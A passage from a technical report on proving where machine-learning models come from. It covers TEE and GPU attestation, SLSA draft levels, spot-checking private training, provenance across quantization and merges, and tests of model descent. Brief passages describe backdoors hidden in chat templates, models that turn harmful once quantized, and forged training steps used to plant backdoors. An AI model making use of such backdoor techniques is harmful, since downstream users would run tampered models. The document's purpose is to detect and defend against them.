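The link holds only if the private key never leaves the virtual machine and the agent signs only checkpoints that the job produced. If the agent signs any digest it receives, Alder can send it the digest of a different model. The measurements identify the agent's code, so a reviewer can look for this flaw, but a valid quote does not rule it out. The measurements may also not cover the training script. If the virtual machine downloads the script after booting, the agent has to hash the script and include the digest in A.

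A virtual machine loses its key when it crashes, so its replacement has to create a new key and get a new quote. This fits the practice of attesting a long run in segments. Each segment's statement can include its own quote, and the agent can check the previous segment's signature before loading that segment's checkpoint.

### The GPU's identity, firmware and encrypted link

The quote described above covers only the CPU, but almost all the arithmetic in a large training run happens on GPUs. A confidential GPU has a mode that isolates its workload and attests to the GPU's identity and firmware. NVIDIA introduced this mode in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200.

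*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU joins the TEE. NVIDIA gives each chip an identity by building a private key into it at the factory. At start-up, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if others can read the messages.

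From then on they encrypt the data they exchange. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends keep a counter so that an attacker can't replay an old message. The GPU also signs a report containing its firmware measurements. The system allows programs to run on the GPU only after a verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says the company's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. The verifier also needs to know that both came from the same system. Otherwise Alder could present a report from a genuine confidential GPU in another building while training on an ordinary one. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA said that binding separate devices together so that nobody can relay or substitute a report is still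 an open problem.

Another weakness is that Alder's eight H100s exchange unencrypted data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Someone who could tap the connection could read or alter the gradients. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 don't encrypt NVLink traffic, but Blackwell GPUs do.

### SLSA's draft track for build environments

SLSA's existing Build Levels assume the build platform is sound. SLSA's Build Environment track, a working draft, adds evidence about the machines that platform runs on.

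| Level | Main evidence | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed provenance for the machine image, which the platform checks before using it | The build platform and the computers it runs on |
| 2 | A quote from the host showing that the virtual machine started from the expected image | The host's software and hardware |
| 3 | A quote from the hardware showing that the host also started in the expected state | The hardware, against anyone without physical access |

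From Level 2, the build agent also signs a statement that ties the boot quote to one build's identifier. This serves a similar purpose to the run entry in Alder's statement A, but the draft does not require the same key to sign the output.

Level 2 would do little to convince someone who distrusts Alder, because its quote normally comes from a virtual security chip that the host's software provides, and Alder controls the hosts in its cluster. At Level 3, the signature comes from physical hardware. In practice, this requires a protected virtual machine of the kind described above.

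Even at Level 3, SLSA treats the control plane as trusted, because the control plane verifies the quotes and sends the virtual machine its instructions. Platforms may let users bring in a third-party verifier instead, and a suspicious client would want to insist on this. The platform would also have to remove any back door from the control plane into the virtual machine, such as remote login.

The draft claims that Level 3 provides evidence of the environment's integrity throughout its lifetime, but the Level 3 requirements cover only the state at boot. Hardware-attested checks during the build are left to a possible Level 4. The lifetime claim therefore depends on the TEE keeping intruders out after boot.

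In the draft of early 2026, the section on distributed builds contained only the word "TODO", so the draft did not cover training jobs that span several machines. A developer would have to decide which machine signs the checkpoint and how that machine confirms that every other machine contributing gradients has also passed attestation. The track also requires a hosted build platform and leaves support for builds directly on physical machines to a future version.

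### Training on a CPU, or using one to check a GPU

*Atlas*, a prototype from Intel Labs, implements much of this chain. A client program runs alongside each stage of a Kubeflow pipeline. It hashes the stage's inputs and outputs, collects TDX measurements, and signs a record of the stage with a key generated in the TEE. Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its original data. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of the Rekor log.

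The Atlas paper tests the system on two fine-tuning jobs, one adapting BERT, a small language model, and the other a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training overhead stayed under 8% in all tests, and in the BERT case it came mostly from writing the records. The paper describes these measurements as preliminary. Its security evaluation argues from the design and reports no attempted attacks.

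Atlas protects data in transit between the CPU and GPU, but its TEE measurements do not yet cover the GPU itself. The researchers expect confidential GPUs to fill that gap. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much overhead attested GPU training would add.

Training entirely inside a CPU's TEE is rarely practical. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026), Ge, Qu and colleagues estimate that it would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on a GPU for their language tasks. Their scheme trains on an ordinary GPU and uses a CPU's TEE to spot-check the training.

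The scheme is for differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. The training code caps each example's influence and then adds random noise to the update. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to promise privacy and secretly leave the noise out.

At each step:

- the GPU computes the capped gradients for the batch and sends their average to the TEE
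- the TEE rejects the average if it exceeds the cap, and otherwise decides at random whether to check the step
- for a checked step, the TEE recomputes the average itself and compares the two
- the TEE adds the noise, updates its own copy of the weights, and sends the GPU the random seed for the noise so that it can make the same update

The GPU has to submit its result before the trusted execution environment (TEE) decides whether to check it. The TEE also chooses the seed that sets the batch order, so the company can't pick a convenient one. When training ends, the TEE releases its own copy of the weights with a certificate.

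If the TEE checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of M forged steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With a 10% checking rate, the chance of detection is 99.5% for 50 forged steps, 65% for ten and 10% for one. These figures assume that each forgery is large enough to fail a check. Smaller ones could pass, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently and the TEE has to allow for that. The TEE therefore keeps a running total of the differences it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large.

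On the language tasks, checking 10% of steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, and checking 15% added up to 30.2%. These tests used versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards, on a single GPU. The TEE used 64 virtual CPUs for checking and sometimes fell behind on the largest model. A model with billions of parameters would need far more CPU power or a lower checking rate.

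Ge and colleagues accept that a company may forge fewer than 50 steps without being caught. In their tests, 50 forged steps improved accuracy or text quality by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. With 120 forged steps out of 5,000, an image model's accuracy rose from 72% to 85% at the weakest privacy setting they tried. Checking 2% of steps would miss all 120 forged ones about 9% of the time.

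The 50-step allowance is harder to justify for provenance in general, because it assumes that the company wants a more accurate model. A company with another aim, such as planting a backdoor, might need fewer steps. The researchers' worst-case analysis shows that forged steps aimed at one person's data could weaken that person's privacy guarantee by a factor in the hundreds.

### Training across several confidential GPUs

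Confidential GPUs remove the need to recompute steps on a CPU, but they have to encrypt their communication. In data-parallel training, each GPU processes its own part of the batch, and the GPUs then combine their gradients, often by passing pieces of them around a ring. With N GPUs this takes 2(N − 1) rounds, or six for four GPUs. In every round, each GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives.

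An early estimate made this look prohibitively slow. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) emulated the encryption on four GPUs and found that training steps took 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, a language model whose training involved many small messages, steps took 41.6 times as long. Grouping the gradients into larger messages reduced this to 3.03 times.

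Measurements on newer hardware are much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared training with and without protection on the same eight-B200 server, whose GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware.

| Model and number format | Protection off | Protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
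| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs and found that the arithmetic ran at almost full speed. They did not measure how long attestation takes. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the gap between their results does not measure the hardware improvement alone.

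Protection also disables the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools, because these could leak information about the workload. This makes it harder for engineers to find out why a large run has slowed down. NVIDIA offers a development mode that turns these tools back on, so a verifier should check that the GPU was not in that mode.

Published measurements of training overhead seem to cover only single servers. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance for running finished models, but its own results show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. An 11–13% slowdown would add six or seven days to a 54-day stretch of training like Llama 3's if the percentage stayed the same at that scale, but communication between servers is likely to increase it.

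Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. On the B200 system, protection blocks this, so data sent to a GPU in another server has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU, and adding CPU threads did not make them faster. They did not measure training across servers. Once hardware and drivers support it, a newer standard called TDISP would let the GPU and the network card join the TEE directly and exchange data without going through the CPUs.

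NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, covers more hardware. It is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Nertney and Gilson also described an NVIDIA method for confidential computing across several servers, and said that attesting dozens of chips as one trusted system is a challenge. Even so, a run on 16,000 GPUs would fill more than 220 such racks. Each replacement for a failed machine would have to pass attestation before it received any weights. At the rate of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, this could happen several times a day.

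### What happens after loading

A quote shows what a machine loaded, but not every step it then executed. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the loaded software, the original quote remains valid.

This can happen on the GPU as well. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) cites a demonstration in which an attacker used a memory error in a GPU program to redirect its execution, which a check at load time cannot detect. It adds that an attacker could make the CPU launch the wrong GPU program, or the right one with the wrong settings, even when every program is genuine.

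WarpGuard records the path the code takes on both processors and compares it with the paths the program permits. Because GPUs run thousands of threads at once, it records one entry for each group of 32 threads that execute together. The prototype detected the redirection attack. It runs on a small computer for robots and was tested on finished models, not during training. WarpGuard assumes that the operating system and drivers are not compromised, and it does not check for attacks that change only data.

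Alder could mislead its client without exploiting a bug. The TEE would run a training script even if the script read its learning rate from an undeclared settings file or downloaded finished weights, and the agent would sign the result. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* notes that an approved measurement identifies the software but does not establish that it is safe. The client therefore has to review the training code, and the agent has to block undeclared inputs, as in a hermetic build.

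### The chip maker and physical attacks

All of this evidence depends on trusting the chip makers. NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs a service that checks evidence against them. Intel and AMD have similar control over their CPUs. Anyone who obtained a maker's signing keys could certify a fake chip. A quote also would not reveal a flaw that the maker had left in a genuine chip.

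Attackers with physical access may not need the maker's keys. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap electronics to observe a server's memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that still had trusted status. They also showed that such keys could defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so that a workload could appear protected when it wasn't. Two other attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works on the newer type and affects the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD.

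Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither planned to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. SLSA's draft also accepts physical attacks as a remaining risk at Level 3. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices that tap the memory or the connection to the GPU as a goal, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail tapped the CPU's memory with parts that anyone can buy, so it could fall under either the goal or the exclusion.

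These attacks matter more for provenance than for many other uses of TEEs. A hospital that rents a cloud server mainly worries about the provider's staff, who would be taking a large risk by tampering with the hardware. A dishonest model producer may own the data centre and can tamper with the machines in private. With one extracted key, it could sign a quote for software it never ran and attach the quote to any checkpoint. As Pogorelec points out, no one can tell from a valid signature whether the key was stolen.

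A verifier can reduce this risk by requiring the run to take place in a data centre the producer does not control, and by accepting quotes only from specific chips known to be there. The verifier then relies less on the chip maker and more on the data centre's operator. If the producer insists on using its own machines, the verifier needs evidence that does not depend on a hardware key staying secret, such as an outside auditor's recomputation of selected steps.

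## Keeping the chain through fine-tuning, quantization and format conversion

A platform's signature or a chip's attestation quote can tie a training run to one checkpoint, but few people run that exact file. Developers fine-tune the model, merge in extra weights, quantize it and convert it for other software, and each change gives it a new digest. A customer who hashes the final download can trace it back to the original run only if someone recorded every change in between.

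Treating each change as a build whose dependencies include the earlier model keeps the chain intact. Suppose Alder wants its support model (7c4e…) to run on laptops. It made that model by fine-tuning `base-8b` (c06b…), and now makes four more changes.

| Step | New digest | What to record besides the parent model | Can a verifier redo it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 7c4e… | Code, data root, settings | Usually not |
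| Reinforcement learning | 83be… | Tasks, reward model, grader code, rollout log | Usually not |
| Adapter merge | 2fd7… | Adapter, scaling factor, number format, tool version | Probably, with the same software |
| Conversion to GGUF | 6ac9… | Converter version, tokenizer, chat template | Yes, with the same converter |
| 4-bit quantization | f054… | Calibration file, precision of each tensor, tool release, build settings | Yes, if the record is complete |

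A verifier starts from f054… and follows the parent digests back to c06b…, as with the segments of a long run.

### What each step adds to the record

Alder's reinforcement learning uses a reward model, which scores answers. The reward model's digest belongs in the record because a different reward model would have produced different weights. The reward model also has its own provenance, including the human ratings used to train it. If Alder updates the reward model partway through, the record needs a digest for each version and the round in which that version was first used.

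An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. In LoRA, a common method, merging the adapter changes each affected weight matrix W to

W′ = W + sBA

where B and A are the adapter's two small matrices and s is a scaling factor. Alder should also record which model the adapter was trained on. An adapter made for 7c4e… will merge into 83be… without any error, because the shapes match, and the result may be slightly worse for no visible reason.

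Merging an adapter often leaves some layers unchanged, and a verifier can check this by comparing layer digests. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that signs models on the GPU and can compute a digest for each layer as well as for the whole model. If Alder's adapter affects only half the layers, the digests of the other half should still match the parent's.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The converter packs the tokenizer and the chat template into the same file as the weights. The chat template wraps text around a user's message before the model processes it, so changing the template can change the model's answers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites backdoors that attackers placed in the template without changing the weights.

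Quantization needs the most detailed record. In a typical 4-bit format, small blocks of weights share a scale, and the file stores each weight as one of 16 levels. The tool searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most. Someone makes this file by running the model on sample text, a step known as calibration. The main entries in Alder's record might be:

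```
"subject": [
  {"name": "helpdesk-8b-q4.gguf", "digest": {"sha256": "f054…"}}
],
"externalParameters": {"type": "Q4_K_M"},
"internalParameters": {
  "processor": "x86-64",
  "compiler": "gcc 14",
  "fusedMultiplyAdd": "off"
},
"resolvedDependencies": [
  {"name": "helpdesk-8b-f16.gguf", "digest": {"sha256": "6ac9…"}},
  {"name": "importance-matrix",    "digest": {"sha256": "90b1…"}},
  {"name": "tensor-precisions",    "digest": {"sha256": "1c7a…"}},
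  {"name": "llama.cpp",            "digest": {"gitCommit": "e37d…"}}
]
```

SLSA's fields can hold all of this, but nothing requires a producer to fill them in this way. Liu and Tsai found that none of the signing and attestation specifications they examined requires producers to list the importance matrix as an input to quantization.

### Redoing a quantization

Fine-tuning is hard to check by repeating it, because running the same job twice usually gives different weights. A developer can instead record the steps for later replay. In Liu and Sharma's test, this made training a 2-billion-parameter model take at most 19% longer. Conversion and quantization are much easier to check because they apply a fixed procedure to fixed inputs, so a verifier can run the tool again and compare the files bit for bit.

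Liu and Tsai tested how often the public could do this. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file. In 148 of these, the full-precision weights and any calibration file were available in principle. None recorded the full build environment, and only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM processor.

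The first missing setting was the precision of each tensor (an array of weights). "Q4_K_M" is a preset, and the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the preset does. The file's header lists each tensor's precision, so a verifier can recover this setting.

The second was a compiler setting. A processor can compute a × b + c as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as two operations, which round twice. The default ARM build fused them and the default x86 build did not. The difference in rounding sometimes changed which scale the tool chose, and therefore the stored weights. With fusing switched off, the two platforms produced identical files in all four formats the researchers compared on a recent release. Switching it off raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. However, llama.cpp did not switch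 fusing off by default.

The eighth file came from an older release of the tool, which is tailored to the processor of the machine that compiles it. None of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried produced a matching file.

In the one repository where they tested conversion, the researchers reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly from the original developer's checkpoint. A newer converter produced the same weights but different metadata, which changes the file's digest. They could not reproduce an importance matrix, even with the same sample text and the stated release, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were typically about five parts in 100,000, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Alder therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just a link to the sample text.

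A verifier who accepts near matches to allow for harmless rounding differences also accepts deliberate edits of a similar size. Liu and Tsai showed that small, targeted edits could change a model's answer and still pass their statistical checks, but an exact comparison would catch any such edit.

Even an exact match only shows that somebody performed the step honestly. Researchers have built full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them, and redoing the quantization would reproduce the same bad model. An honestly quantized model may also be broken. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines this separate question by testing whether quantized files in public registries work at all.

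### Why SLSA levels do not carry over

Every model in Alder's chain can have a Level 3 record even if `base-8b` has no provenance, because SLSA grades each build separately from its inputs.

SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that, to keep the problem tractable, a level doesn't require the same level from every dependency. If it did, nobody could reach a level until everyone upstream had, and work would have to start at the beginning of the supply chain, which SLSA considers the least risky part.

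That reasoning makes sense for a program with hundreds of small libraries. But a fine-tuned model gets nearly all of its abilities from one base model, so an unattested base model may well be the riskiest part of the chain.

A buyer should ask what level each link has. For Alder's final model, the answer could be Level 3 from c06b… onwards and nothing before it. In that case, Alder can vouch for its own tuning data but not for the base model's.

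The base model's digest is still worth recording because companies can use it to find affected models if someone later discovers a backdoor in c06b…. To judge the base model itself, companies can follow SLSA's suggestion to apply its levels recursively, checking each dependency's own provenance.

### Linking the signatures

Signatures identify who made the model at each link. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, released in 2025. The training job gets a certificate that names the job or developer responsible and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. Before Alder's quantization job loads 6ac9…, it can check that the conversion job signed that file.

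But signing two models does not link one to the other. In *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later release, the signed statement still lists only the model's own files, so the signature on f054… does not establish that the file came from 6ac9…. Sigstore described trusted provenance as a future step. For now, a separate provenance statement has to supply the link.

This matters most when a stranger quantizes the model, as often happens, because the stranger could validly sign a tampered file. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend that whoever quantizes a model also sign a list of the inputs, so that independent parties can repeat the quantization and log whether the result matched.

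The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on signing calls for a new signature on every derived model, including fine-tuned, distilled and quantized ones. It also separates three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain digest, that it came from certain inputs by a certain process, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The second kind links a derived model to its parent.

The paper also suggests computing one root hash over all of a model's files. If signing and provenance tools both used it, they would avoid the mismatched folder hashes in Google's proof of concept, and Alder could identify a parent model by a single digest.

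"Signature chaining and lineage" is the second of the coalition's three maturity levels. The coalition expects many upstream models to lack detailed records and asks for fallbacks that preserve partial verification. For example, Alder could sign a statement that it found no provenance for c06b…. A downstream company would then know that the gap was in the original model's records and not in the paperwork it received.

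The links also need checking, and Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines the evidence before a model enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. With a gate at every handover, Alder finds a missing record before it pays for tuning, rather than when a customer asks for it.

### Merges and distillation

Developers also combine whole models, usually fine-tunes of the same base. In the simplest merge, each weight in the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its parents. The record needs every parent's digest, the mixture weights (which may differ by layer), the merging method and the tool version. Some methods randomly drop part of each parent's changes, so for those the record also needs the seed.

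A merge of three models that are each merges of three can have nine grandparents, and a claim that certain data was excluded from training has to hold for all of them. One undocumented ancestor leaves the claim unsupported.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The training code never loads the teacher's weights, so an automatic list of dependencies may leave the teacher out. The developer should record the teacher's digest, the prompts, the sampling settings and the outputs. If the teacher is behind another company's service, the developer can record only its advertised name and the dates in place of a digest.

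### A 4-bit copy with no record

Suppose a stranger uploads `quick-support-q4.gguf` with no description, and a shop wants to use it. Alder has published its 16-bit GGUF file, 6ac9…, and its importance matrix. The shop can try four things.

1. Compare digests. The file's digest does not match f054… or any other model of Alder's. An honest copy could also fail this test, since a different build would change it.
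2. Read the header. It gives the precision of each tensor, the tokenizer and the chat template, and may name an importance matrix. It has no standard field for the tool's release or build settings.
3. Compare weights with likely parents. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that samples the same positions in two models and measures how closely the weights align. From 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte file, it gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B a score of 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.
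4. Try to rebuild the file. The shop quantizes 6ac9… with the precisions in the header, using several releases and build settings, with and without Alder's importance matrix.

If one of the rebuilds has exactly the same weights, the shop knows where the weights came from and that nobody edited them. It still has to compare the tokenizer and chat template. If no rebuild matches, the stranger may have used another calibration file or tampered with the weights, and the shop can't easily tell which.

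The third step can narrow down the model family but has trouble telling closely related models apart. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does. The shop could probably establish that the file descends from `base-8b`, but it might not be able to tell whether the stranger started from 83be… or 2fd7…, or did some extra tuning first. It also can't determine who made the file, when, or with what calibration text.

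The sensible choice for this shop is to ignore the upload and make its own quantized copy of 6ac9…. The investigation is worthwhile only when the parent isn't available or the copy's origin is in dispute.

Missing records are common. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent. For merges, their tool can sometimes recover the recipe. Since the merged weights y are roughly a mixture of the parents' weights xᵢ,

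y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

the tool solves for the shares αᵢ that fit best. For Monarch-7B, whose published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It works only if the investigator already suspects the right parents. When the researchers left out the true parent of another model, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent, though it declined to label the result a merge.

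### Testing descent from weights

A similarity score means little unless it is compared with the scores of unrelated models. The accuser's 96.8% figure in the Upstage dispute had this weakness. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a similar dispute in 2025 over a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba one. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated pairs.

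*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models were trained independently. It computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the two models began from independent random weights. The test works because the hidden units within a layer have no natural order, so renumbering them, along with their connections, would not change the model's behavior. If two models are independent, unit 500 of one has no special reason to resemble unit 500 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but keeps their order, so a fine-tuned model's units can still resemble those in the same positions in the original.

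The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering and combines the results from all the layers. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was derived from its parent. The study also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2.

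Someone trying to evade the test could defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second version pairs the units twice, using two sets of signals inside each layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. This version also works across different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Its results behaved like p-values on the 141 pairs of unrelated models, though they are not exact p-values.

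Neither version of the test can distinguish a parent model from a sibling. If Alder's model and a rival's are both fine-tunes of `base-8b`, the test will show that they are related even though neither company copied the other.

### Testing descent from answers

These tests need both sets of weights, which a company that offers its model only as a service won't provide. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data instead. Models tend to remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. A developer can therefore query a suspect model for the probability it gives to each training example, and compute

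ρ = rank correlation of log μ(xᵢ) with tᵢ

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability of example xᵢ and tᵢ is its place in the training order. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is independent, any correlation is due to chance. The effect is small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Subtracting the scores of a model known to be independent cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

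The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models, using about 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

The test also exposed an error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped. The model was supposed to have trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its answers tracked the order of the data in the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Signing that documentation would not have corrected the error.

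The test is much weaker when only a sample of text is available, without access to the model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another worked with a few hundred tokens but required retraining copies of the developer's model on reshuffled data.

The developer also has to reveal at least part of the training order before outsiders can check the result, and they need some assurance that the order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could query a rival's model, sort its own training data by the scores, and present that as the training order. Logging a data root and sampler seed before the training run would rule this out, which gives developers a reason to commit to their data even if no regulator asks.

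Distillation remains the hardest case. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher because it started from its own random weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a weight-based score that perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from both independent and distilled models in its benchmarks. The score is therefore useful for proving that weights were copied, but not for detecting that a model was distilled from a teacher.

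Tests on models' answers have so far not provided a way to identify an undeclared teacher. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the words they choose, and examined five student models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the method ranked the model each student started from first in one case and second in the other four. Its test for the teacher's influence did not clearly distinguish the students from other models by Chinese laboratories (p = 0.13). An undeclared teacher may therefore leave no evidence that an outsider can use, unless the developer kept the prompts and outputs.

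## Why training runs rarely reproduce exactly, and what determinism costs

A verifier who trusts neither the producer's signature nor its hardware can rebuild the artifact from the declared inputs and compare the results. SLSA calls a build reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. In a verified reproducible build, two or more independent platforms repeat the build to corroborate its provenance.

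For ordinary software, matching results from independent rebuilds are strong evidence that a program was built from its stated source. If SolarWinds' Orion build had been reproducible, rebuilding it from the clean repository on a second platform would have produced a different program from the tampered one, and the mismatch would have exposed the attack. Rebuilding also works against a dishonest producer, who can sign a false record but can't change what somebody else's compiler produces.

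SLSA lists several limits of reproducible builds. Rebuilding from poisoned source code produces the same poisoned program. If all the rebuilders run the same pipeline software, one vulnerability in it could compromise them all. The owner of closed-source code also has to let outsiders see it. SLSA therefore accepts verified reproducible builds as one way to meet its requirements but does not require them.

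Training has a more basic problem, which is that an honest rebuild usually gives different weights.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most numbers in a training run are in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of the rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating point:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

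100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The format keeps 24 binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. In the second line, −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. Counting up by ones in bfloat16 stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits to reduce rounding error, but the order in which numbers are added still affects the last digits.

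Training consists largely of long sums. In the largest Llama 3 model, each output of a typical matrix multiplication is the sum of 16,384 products. A GPU splits such a sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then adds the partial results, in an order that depends on several factors.

Thread scheduling can change the order of additions between two runs on the same GPU. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients for the layers that relate tokens to one another. Many processors on the GPU add to a shared total, each as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies.

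Kernels, the programs that run on a GPU, also split sums in different ways. One kernel may assign each output to a single group of threads, while another divides the sum among several groups to keep more of the chip busy. Software often picks the kernel or the split according to the shape of the input, so the batch size can change how a sum is split. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines this in trained models, which can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the most probable token. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab traced this mainly to servers processing each prompt alongside a varying number of others, which changes the order of the sums.

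The number of GPUs can also affect whether a run reproduces exactly. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, give an example from mixture-of-experts models. Each GPU usually adds up the outputs of its own experts in 32 bits, then rounds the total to 16 bits before sending it on. If a developer spreads the same experts over more GPUs, the rounding happens at different points in the sum. Ordinary data loaders may also reorder the records when the number of GPUs changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps each batch the same regardless of the number of GPUs.

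Finally, different GPU models have different numbers of processors and different cache sizes, so libraries divide the same multiplication differently on each.

### How small differences grow

At first, these differences affect only the last digits of some numbers. But each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference at one step changes the gradients at the next. Parts of the training process can amplify the difference. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's adjustment by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move by a normal amount, in a direction that rounding may determine. In a mixture-of-experts model, a slightly different score can send a token to another expert.

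Zhu, Xin and colleagues measured the effect in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another recomputes their probabilities for training. The probabilities should match because both programs use the same weights, but the typical mismatch was 65–96% as large as the change from one training step. In a run on a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. When the researchers removed the mismatch, the model improved throughout.

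### Three GPU types and a log of rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, tested whether training repeats exactly under the usual precautions of fixing the software version and random seed and turning on the library's deterministic options. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Runs on one type of GPU repeated exactly, but three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced three different models, whose weights moved further apart as training went on.

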